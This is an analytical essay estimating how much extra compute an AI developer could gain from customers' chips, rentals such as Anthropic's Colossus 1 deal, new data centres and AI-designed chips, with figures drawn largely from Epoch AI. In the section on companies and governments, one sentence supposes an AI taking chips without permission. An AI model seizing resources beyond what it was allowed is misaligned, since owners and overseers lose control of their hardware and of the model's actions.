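Roughly 16 million of the about 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI assumed chips take three months to go from sale to operation. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running. Epoch AI also estimated how much computing capacity each of five leading developers was using at the time.

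| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five had 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. Other companies probably used most of the rest to run smaller developers' models, freely available models, and non-language systems, such as those that choose which posts people see on social media.

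AI companies often don't own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google owned about a quarter of the total, but it rented out much of this and used another part for search and advertising, so its AI lab had no clear lead over OpenAI in compute.

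The world's total AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, down from Emberson's average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The amount of compute that chip companies sell each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the world's total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach about 42 million H100e by the end of the year.

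OpenAI has grown faster than this, roughly quadrupling its compute in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic was probably growing even faster. They could do this because other businesses had most of the world's chips, and the two companies could outbid other users for them.

### Taking chips from customers

About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, so the company could have doubled its research compute, a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude, by cutting them off.

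Anthropic would have gained less from moving all its compute to research. It spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running models for customers, according to Epoch AI, so the move would have given it about 1.7 times as much research compute. That may be too high, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services, and Anthropic may not be able to use those chips for anything else. Epoch AI estimated that they made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute. Without them, the gain falls to about 1.5-fold, or 0.2 OOMs.

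The fastest way for a developer to get more hardware is to reassign the chips that serve its customers, because it already controls those chips. But the customers pay for them. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and a developer that cut off a user base like that would soon have trouble covering its costs. It could start with free users, or keep its products running at a slower speed. A developer that expected a far more capable AI within weeks might think the lost revenue was worth it, but it could reassign those chips only once.

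### Taking over every chip in the world

The number of AI chips already running limits how much a developer can gain by acquiring them. If OpenAI had taken over every other AI chip running in the world at the end of 2025, it would have gone from 1.74 million H100e to about 16 million, a gain of about ninefold. That is just under one order of magnitude, or about a year of recent growth in effective compute. If only 12 million H100e were running, the gain would have been sevenfold.

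The table shows what OpenAI could have gained from smaller acquisitions.

| What OpenAI adds to its own chips | Total H100e | Gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre with 300,000 H100e | 2.0 million | 1.2× | 0.07 |
| All of Anthropic's compute | 2.9 million | 1.7× | 0.2 |
| The compute of all four other leading developers | 6.1 million | 3.5× | 0.5 |
| Everything that the five largest owners have | about 11 million | 6.5× | 0.8 |
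| Every running AI chip | 16 million | 9× | 0.96 |

A smaller developer could multiply its compute by more, but only because it starts with less. SpaceXAI would have increased its compute 26-fold, or 1.4 OOMs, to the same 16 million H100e as OpenAI.

The limit is higher for research compute alone. About half of OpenAI's compute was used to serve customers, so if OpenAI had taken over all the world's chips and used them only for research, its research compute would have risen about 18-fold, or 1.3 orders of magnitude.

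In practice these gains would be smaller. Many of the chips are old, some need different software, and they are spread over many buildings. The largest site at the end of 2025, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100e, or 3% of the running total, according to Epoch AI. Scattered chips can run many copies of an AI or many small experiments. Using them all for one training run would be much harder, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly.

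The limit will also fall if the leading developers keep outgrowing everyone else. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If they then had equal shares, either one could increase its compute only 2.5-fold, or 0.4 OOMs, by taking over all the rest. So the later human-level AI arrives, the less its developer may gain from other people's chips, though it will have far more of its own.

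### Anthropic and Colossus 1

In May 2026, Anthropic gained access to a large number of chips unusually quickly by arranging to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, and it had to limit how much customers could use its products. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Musk had been calling Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal.

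Anthropic announced a deal for compute from SpaceX on 6 May and expected to have more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Those chips are equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. They would add 25%, or 0.1 orders of magnitude, to the 1.19 million H100 equivalents that Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and a smaller percentage to whatever it had by May. A 25% gain is little more than a month of progress at the baseline rate.

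Anthropic agreed to a high price for SpaceX's computing capacity. It will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, with a lower fee while capacity ramped up in May and June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If the money paid only for Colossus 1, each H100-equivalent would cost about $5.70 an hour. The true price was lower because the deal also included part of a newer site, Colossus 2. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic paid about $2 an hour in 2024. Rental prices across the industry rose about 30% in early 2026.

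Renting all the world's other running chips would have cost OpenAI more than $700 billion a year at $5.70 an hour, and about $250 billion even at $2 an hour. Anthropic, the faster-growing of the two companies, was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute by the third quarter of 2026. A company that tried to rent everything would also push up the price, because other users would bid against it.

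The deal was probably about as easy as such deals get, because a single owner controlled the whole site and had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. SpaceX described the arrangement in its prospectus as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity" (quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*). Few owners have that much spare capacity. *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that tenants were filling new data centres as soon as builders finished them.

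Either side can also end the deal with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic's AI began to improve very quickly, SpaceX might want the chips back. Anthropic would still have them during the notice period, which would cover much of a takeoff lasting a few months but little of one lasting several years.

### Installing chips that have already been delivered

If chips usually start running three months after they are sold, about four million H100e had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025. Switching them all on would have raised the world's running total by only a quarter. If the usual delay was six months, eight million were waiting, and switching them on would have raised the total by two-thirds, or 0.2 OOMs.

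A single developer could gain much more if it got all of them. Four million extra H100e would have given OpenAI 3.3 times as much compute. But the chips already had buyers, and many were in transit or inside half-built servers. Some may have been waiting for a building or electricity, and faster installation would not have brought those online sooner.

Chip buyers also try not to stockpile, because unused chips lose value quickly as better ones come out. Amazon typically buys servers and network equipment only "a few months" before a data centre opens, according to Bryant (2026) in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*. A developer looking for unused chips would therefore usually find only a few months' supply.

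Another option is to replace old chips in buildings that already have power. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's GB200 does about 1.8 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as an H100, counting the power used by the rest of the server. A data centre full of H100s could therefore gain about 0.25 OOMs of compute without a larger electricity supply. Replacing working chips is expensive, but the owner would not have to wait for a grid connection.

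### Building new data centres

Epoch AI tracks large data centres using satellite images and permits. Its times from the start of construction to operation range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). These sites are designed for a gigawatt (GW) or more of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear plant. Five were due to reach that size in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). The fastest was Colossus 2, with a target of 12 months.

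The last stage can be very quick. Epoch AI's records show no running chips at Colossus 2 on 8 September 2025, about 280,000 H100e on 19 October and about 560,000 the following April. Most builders take longer. When it has no better information, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the first working chips, or longer if it can't see cooling or power equipment.

Getting power to a data centre often takes longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that building the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most of the United States, but the average wait for power is four years. Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power on site, but manufacturers can't make gas turbines fast enough to meet demand. According to Bryant, Morgan Stanley expects the power available to American data centres through 2028 to fall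 about a third short of what the chips sold in that period would need.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. A company should be willing to pay twice the usual price for electricity if that lets it open a year earlier. Developers therefore already have strong reasons to build as fast as they can. A very capable AI might plan construction better or fill in permit applications faster, but it would still need electricians, turbines and cooling equipment.

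Money may also run short. The world is spending almost $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of the five largest owners was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once it does, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings.

A tenfold increase in the world's chips would cost far more than anyone has spent on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and a gigawatt can run GB200s equivalent to about 1.2 million H100e. Adding 144 million H100e to the 16 million running at the end of 2025 would therefore require about 120 GW and cost more than $5 trillion. Newer chips would reduce the cost per H100e, but even at half the price, the total would be two and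 a half times what the world is spending in 2026.

### The disagreement over 2027

In October 2026, Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros and two colleagues at the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that the world would add more than 50 GW of data centres in 2027, about as much as it had built in total by the end of 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner thought an earlier forecast of 43 GW was too high, and his hunch was only about 25 GW.

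In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) replied that just 40 sites at an advanced stage of construction would provide more than 24 GW in 2027. Most of these sites were more than half finished and already had cooling and electrical equipment outside. Ontiveros et al. were also tracking several hundred other advanced sites, and developers had signed nearly $1 trillion of binding leases during the year. This is good evidence that 25 GW is too low, unless many of the sites fall behind schedule at once.

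Construction, power and financing might all limit how quickly planned data centers open. Bryant reported that companies had not yet broken ground on half of the large projects announced for 2026, and that first-time developers were responsible for almost half of the planned American capacity. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) described an International Energy Agency report that found power supply barely keeping up. The agency counted 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of about 50 GW. SemiAnalysis expects roughly that much capacity to open in a single year, although its forecast also covers smaller sites. At Epoch AI's typical costs, 50 GW would cost $1.5 trillion to $2.2 trillion, depending on whether the figure includes cooling and other overheads. Ontiveros and colleagues themselves expect interest rates to rise sharply as companies compete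 for the money.

The argument matters a great deal to investors but not much to the speed of a takeoff. If 42 million H100e are running at the start of 2027 and every new gigawatt goes to GB200s, adding 50 GW would raise the total to about 102 million, a gain of 0.38 OOMs, while adding 25 GW would raise it to 72 million, a gain of 0.23. The difference equals less than two months of progress at the baseline rate. The higher total would roughly match the AI 2027 forecast, made in 2025, of 100 million H100e worldwide by December 2027.

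If the builders succeed, chips may become scarce again. Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processors could replace data centres and power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. Li and Bye based their forecast on memory for the same reason. A developer that solved its power problem might find that manufacturers had already promised all their chips to other buyers.

### Companies, governments and AI

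A company has to persuade chip owners to sell or rent. This is easiest when the company needs a small share of the world's chips and has plenty of money, as Anthropic did. A company that wanted most of the world's chips would have to outbid rivals who might also be close to human-level AI and would value the chips just as highly. It might do better by merging with a rival. If OpenAI and Anthropic had merged at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have gained 0.2 OOMs and a second team of researchers.

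A government could get more chips at once by ordering their owners to give them up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and the five largest owners are all American. If the US government had given one developer all the chips those five owned, the developer would have gained about 0.8 OOMs. The developer could use the chips remotely, as cloud customers do, so no equipment would have to move. But the government would be taking computers away from a large part of the economy, and the owners would probably go to court. Such a seizure seems unlikely outside a war or a similar emergency.

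Governments can also shorten the wait for new data centres by speeding up permits and grid connections. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the most attractive places to build, mainly because projects there move fastest. A year's delay would drop the United States to fifth. Such help matters over several years but makes almost no difference to a takeoff that lasts months.

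An AI that took chips without permission would be subject to the same upper limit, and would probably lose them once their owners noticed.

### What more chips can add in a week, a year and three years

The table gives the gain in physical compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs). It starts with OpenAI's position at the end of 2025 and assumes that the world's running total grows 2.6-fold a year.

| Time | Developer keeps the same share of the world's chips | Developer quadruples its chips every year | Developer takes over every running chip |
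|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| One year | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Three years | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

If the developer also stopped serving customers, its research compute would rise by a further 0.3 OOMs in every case.

A developer could realistically expect to gain at most about 0.3 OOMs in a week. Even the Colossus 1 deal took several weeks to deliver 0.1 OOMs. Gaining the full OOM in the last column would require nearly every owner of AI chips to hand them over within days, and no company or government has done anything like that.

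A rich developer can expect to gain about 0.6 OOMs of compute in a year from ordinary purchases and rentals. This would sustain its progress but not speed it up, because the baseline rate of one OOM a year already includes hardware growth of about that size. Taking over every running chip would add another 0.8 OOMs, so if software kept improving at its recent pace, the developer would make nearly two years of progress in one.

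Three years is long enough to build data centres, so most of the gain would come from chips that nobody has made yet. To quadruple its computing power every year for that long, a developer would end up needing about 40% of the world's running chips. Beyond that point, its growth would depend more and more on how fast the world's total grows, and Epoch AI thinks spending could keep up only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy. Even with every running chip in the world, the developer would gain only 2.2 OOMs, and the earlier example needed 3.5 from new hardware. To gain the rest, AI would have to make chips much better or help factories produce far more of them than they are on course to make.

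## Designing better chips and making more of them

Forethought describes two feedback loops through which AI could improve and expand its own hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the thinking at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The same factories then make better chips, which run more and better AI researchers. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories.

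### When hardware progress speeds up by itself

As with software, progress in chip technology accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. On past data, hardware easily meets this condition. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, compared with 1.25 doublings for software. But that spending paid for laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. AI would add only the thinking, so the returns to thinking alone must be lower.

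The argument for the chip production loop is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which is enough for steady exponential growth. Any improvement in the robots raises the growth rate. Scarce materials could slow growth, although innovation has more than made up for shortages in the past.

The loops also help each other. Suppose AI does all the research and spending on chips stays the same. Research effort then grows as fast as software efficiency and chip performance combined, so progress can keep accelerating if

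returns to software research + returns to hardware research > 1

Returns of 0.6 for software and 0.5 for hardware would together be enough for progress to accelerate, though neither would be enough alone. Forethought very roughly estimates the chance of acceleration at 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology alone, 75% for the two together, and 90% once AI also automates chip production. These estimates don't account for regulation or conflict.

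A feedback loop can accelerate and still start slowly. For example, if the first doubling of the world's chip factories took two years and each later doubling took 20% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit into ten years, but the first three, an eightfold gain, would take almost five years.

### From an idea to a working chip

According to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), a new chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to design, and AI is cutting this to under a year. The designers then send the finished design to a factory, a step known as tape-out. In a 2026 study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Epoch AI assumed that it takes five months to go from starting work on the memory wafers (discs of silicon) to a finished AI chip. Installing the chips in a data centre takes another three or four months.

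Some improvements take much longer than others to reach the factory. Manufacturers can often start printing a new circuit design straight away, because they already have the machines. They may need a new type of machine to print smaller transistors, which ASML has to invent and build before the factory can install it. Discoveries in basic materials science can take longer still.

Manufacturers also need practice with new methods. Huawei plans to fit more transistors on a chip by stacking two layers of circuits. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and does not expect to use the method in an AI chip until 2030. Epoch AI explains the choice to start with small chips by calculating how many would work. If 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work, only about 12% of 800 mm² AI chips will work at the same rate of defects. A stack works only if both layers do, so about half of the small stacks would work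 but only about 1% of the large ones. Manufacturers reduce defects by making huge numbers of chips and finding out what went wrong. A very capable AI might replace some of this trial and error with simulation, but nobody knows how much.

In the production loop, construction adds to these delays. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. The chips then need electricity. A new gas plant takes two or three years to build once the turbines are available, and even Chinese builders need about six years for a nuclear reactor.

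Converting existing factories is faster than building new ones. Epoch AI cites a forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will go from 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, a twentyfold rise (1.3 OOMs). But CXMT is starting from almost nothing and can switch some of its capacity from ordinary memory. The world's leading memory makers cannot grow twentyfold in the same way.

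### What AI has done for chip designers

AI has helped design chips for several years. AlphaChip, a Google system from 2020, arranges the blocks of a circuit on a chip, and Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips. Outside researchers dispute how much better it is than conventional tools. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, simplified an arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to use the simpler version in a future chip.

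The best-documented recent case of AI-assisted chip design is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it had developed the chip with Broadcom in nine months "from design to production", with help from its own models. SemiAnalysis took this as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but also credited a strong team, plenty of money and pragmatic design choices.

The nine months cover only part of the work. OpenAI's models were already contributing to the circuits in early 2025, according to *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Testing began in June 2026, and OpenAI planned to use the chips for customer queries later that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). The first tests therefore came almost a year and a half after the first known AI contribution, and useful work would come later. Futurum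 Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* notes that after tape-out, OpenAI still had to check the silicon, raise the share of chips that work, fit them into servers and finish the software. OpenAI also designed Jalapeño only to run models, so the company still depends on Nvidia and others for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

In November, OpenAI reported that its models had reduced the area of the basic circuits in Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13% and in its matrix unit by about 10%, and that tests on the finished chip confirmed the savings. In one multiplier, the models cut the area by 15% and the delay from two clock cycles to one. They also improved some blocks of AMD's flagship graphics chip, which AMD had already optimised heavily, by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. That work took under five months,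 and OpenAI estimated that it would normally have taken about a year.

Design of those blocks therefore went more than twice as fast as usual, but the gains are small. If a 13% saving in area applied to a whole chip, the factory could fit 15% more circuits in the same space. That is 0.06 OOMs, or about three weeks of progress at the baseline rate.

Other systems do more of the work without people. In *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, Darth Sahara (2026) reported that the startup Architect Labs took an AI chip from a written specification to a working prototype in two weeks, with no engineers involved in design, checking or programming. Two weeks is too short to manufacture a new chip, so the prototype presumably ran on reprogrammable hardware. In November, the company's agents designed a new type of general-purpose processor, Frostbite. It achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of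 a simple conventional core, or 3.83 times on the 15 tests for which AI had not tuned the programs, according to Downing (2026) in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. These results came from tests before manufacture, and a simple core is easy to outperform.

Such tools are about to spread. Synopsys, a leading supplier of chip-design software, plans a general release of seven specialised design agents by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Better models may lack training data, though, because chip companies keep most real designs to themselves and, as Forethought notes, experts pass on much of what they know by working alongside apprentices. An AI can test a program in seconds, but it has to wait for a factory to test a new way of making transistors.

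### A tenfold gain in performance per dollar

The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently improved by about 30% a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes 8.8 years. If AI made hardware research ten times as fast, the same gain would take ten and a half months, assuming factories could immediately turn every idea into chips.

In practice, better chips take time. Suppose a tenfold gain comes from four generations of chips, each 1.78 times as good as the one before, and each generation takes nine months to make and install. How long the full gain takes depends on whether designers can start the next generation before the last one is running.

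| Speed of research | Generations overlap | Each generation waits for the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the recent speed | 20 months | 3.9 years |
| 100 times the recent speed | 10 months | 3.1 years |

Chip companies already overlap generations, designing one while factories make another. They can do this because each generation is similar enough to the last that they can predict how it will behave. With a very different technology, they might have to build one generation before they could design the next. They would also have to wait if the AIs designing each generation needed the previous generation's chips to run on.

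The hundredfold row matches the limit in Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson treated equipment as a separate input that AI cannot replace, and made a "wild guess" that unlimited human-level AI with no extra equipment could speed up hardware research about 100-fold, compared with only sixfold for the whole economy. If each generation has to wait for the last, going from ten to a hundred times the research speed saves less than a year, because almost all the remaining time goes to manufacturing and installation.

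Factories also have to make the better chips in large numbers. Suppose spending on chips doubles every year. Combined with the usual 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, that matches the recent 2.6-fold yearly growth in the world's AI compute. Over three years, tenfold faster research would then add about 1.6 OOMs to ordinary growth if chip generations overlap, but only 0.2 if each can start only after the previous one is finished. In the earlier example, a developer that took over every running chip was still 1.3 OOMs short after three years. Overlapping generations would close that gap, but only if chips became about 300 times as good per dollar over those three years.

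### The room left for improvement

The limits on chip technology are easiest to state in terms of energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far the current kind of silicon chip could go. They started with the transistors:

FLOP per joule = 1 / (energy per switch × switches per FLOP)

They estimated that switching a transistor would always release at least 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules, and that a simple 4-bit operation would need 30 to 3,000 switches. This limits efficiency to roughly 3e14 to 1e18 FLOP per joule, with a midpoint of about 2e16. Wires lower the limit further, because a chip has to charge them to send a signal, and the energy this takes per centimetre has hardly fallen in the past ten or twenty years. With wires and leaking current included, the estimate drops to 4.7e15 FLOP per joule, about 200 times the efficiency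 of chips in 2023.

The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, so a 200-fold gain would take 21 years at that pace. The 300-fold gain in the overlapping case is per dollar, not per joule, and prices could fall for reasons other than efficiency. Even so, if the 200-fold limit is right, a data centre with a fixed power supply could not get 300 times the computation from current chip technology.

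Other technologies might do better. Davidson and colleagues based their estimate on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat released by erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, this allows about 3e20 erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least eight bits, which they rounded up to ten to allow for the steps in between. That gives a limit of 3e19 FLOP per joule. The best chips achieve about 1e13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 OOMs.

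This is probably too generous for ordinary computing. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a chip needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to store a bit reliably, which would reduce the room for improvement to between 4.5 and 5.5 OOMs. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, but it is still experimental.

For chip production, Davidson and colleagues took the energy supply as the limit. They estimated that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures by about 3,000 times. Together, these allow a 300,000-fold increase, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

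The estimate for Earth would require covering a large part of the planet with solar panels, and its starting figure for AI's share of electricity is already out of date. The world generates about 3,500 GW of electricity on average. If the 50 GW of data centres that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027 ran constantly, they would use about 1.4% of it, several times the share in the estimate. That would use up most of one OOM of the estimated room for growth within a few years. The remaining room is still very large, but no one could build enough to fill it in the few years that even a slow takeoff would last.

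### Months or years

Some researchers expect hardware to change little until software has produced superintelligence, and then to improve very fast. In Forethought's rapid scenario, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI finds quicker ways to make chips and build factories before software progress slows. As evidence that such speed is physically possible, Forethought notes that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in days.

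The fruit fly is a better guide to how fast production could eventually grow than to its growth in the first few years. A fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs, as Forethought acknowledges. A fly also starts life with all the machinery it needs to reproduce, while a superintelligent AI would have to build its first fast-growing factory with existing machines. Some delays could shrink quickly, though. Manufacturers already move urgent wafers ahead of others, which suggests that wafers spend part of their months in the factory waiting.

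Others expect hardware progress to take years because it depends on experiments, machinery and supply chains. Forethought describes two such scenarios. In one, software progress slows after a gain of about three orders of magnitude, and hardware gradually takes over. In the other, software and chip technology can't sustain acceleration without more factories, so progress starts at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace and becomes extremely fast only later.

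Forecasters can also be too pessimistic about manufacturing. In 2023 Davidson guessed that world spending on AI chips would double about every three years, based on semiconductor revenue, the time needed to build factories and the growth of arms production in wartime. Spending has since roughly doubled every year, probably in part because chipmakers could give AI a larger share of existing factories. They can do this only until AI has most of the suitable capacity.

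A takeoff needs extra hardware most when software progress falls short, which is also when hardware progress is least likely to be fast. Forethought's rapid scenario relies on six orders of magnitude of software progress to produce an AI that can transform manufacturing. If software supplies only one or two, the AI working on chips will be much less capable and will face delays closer to today's. In that case, hardware could make a takeoff over several years much larger, but it is unlikely to make up for the software shortfall within months.

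### Huawei and the limits of energy and money

China's AI industry is a rough test of whether energy and money can replace chipmaking capacity. SemiAnalysis reports that since 2011 China has added electricity capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how this could help China narrow the gap in AI. But US export controls keep China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, which leading AI chips need.

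Cheap electricity partly makes up for weaker chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips and outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip rack. It draws 559 kW, compared with 145 kW for Nvidia's rack, and uses about 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of computing, according to Tom's Hardware.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100e, uses 170 MW of server power and cost $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 and 2.1 kW per H100e, compared with about $37,000 and 0.8 kW at a typical data centre with Nvidia's GB200s. China could probably pay twice as much and use two and a half times the electricity for the same computing capacity. Yet Horinger is one of the country's largest AI sites and has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Cottier and Bye's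 *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), which based its calculation on satellite images and chip sales.

The main problem is the number and quality of the chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei cannot meet demand in China and has shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

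A lack of high-bandwidth memory causes most of China's shortage of AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that China's most advanced factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they made nothing else. Without this memory, most of those dies would be useless for leading AI chips. Using only Chinese-made memory, Huawei might produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI also considered an implausible case in which Huawei spends over $40 billion on smuggled memory that year and gets ten times the domestic supply. Its output would still be 11% of Nvidia's.

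The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, went further in an article arguing for export controls, saying that even if Huawei's production rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's figures do not support this. A hundredfold rise from the 2026 level would bring Huawei's production to 88 million H100e, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make just under 100 million in 2028.

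Huawei's case exaggerates the difficulty for an American developer, which can buy memory and chips that Huawei cannot. But export controls work only because the banned machines are so hard to copy. China has had years, a great deal of money and many skilled engineers, and Epoch AI still doesn't expect it to make its own advanced chip-printing machines until after 2030. An AI no better at engineering than these people could put far more researchers on the problem, but it would still have to build the machines and learn to use them. Its output would also be limited by the scarcest part, so a developer that automated every step of chipmaking except memory would soon have many processors it could not use.
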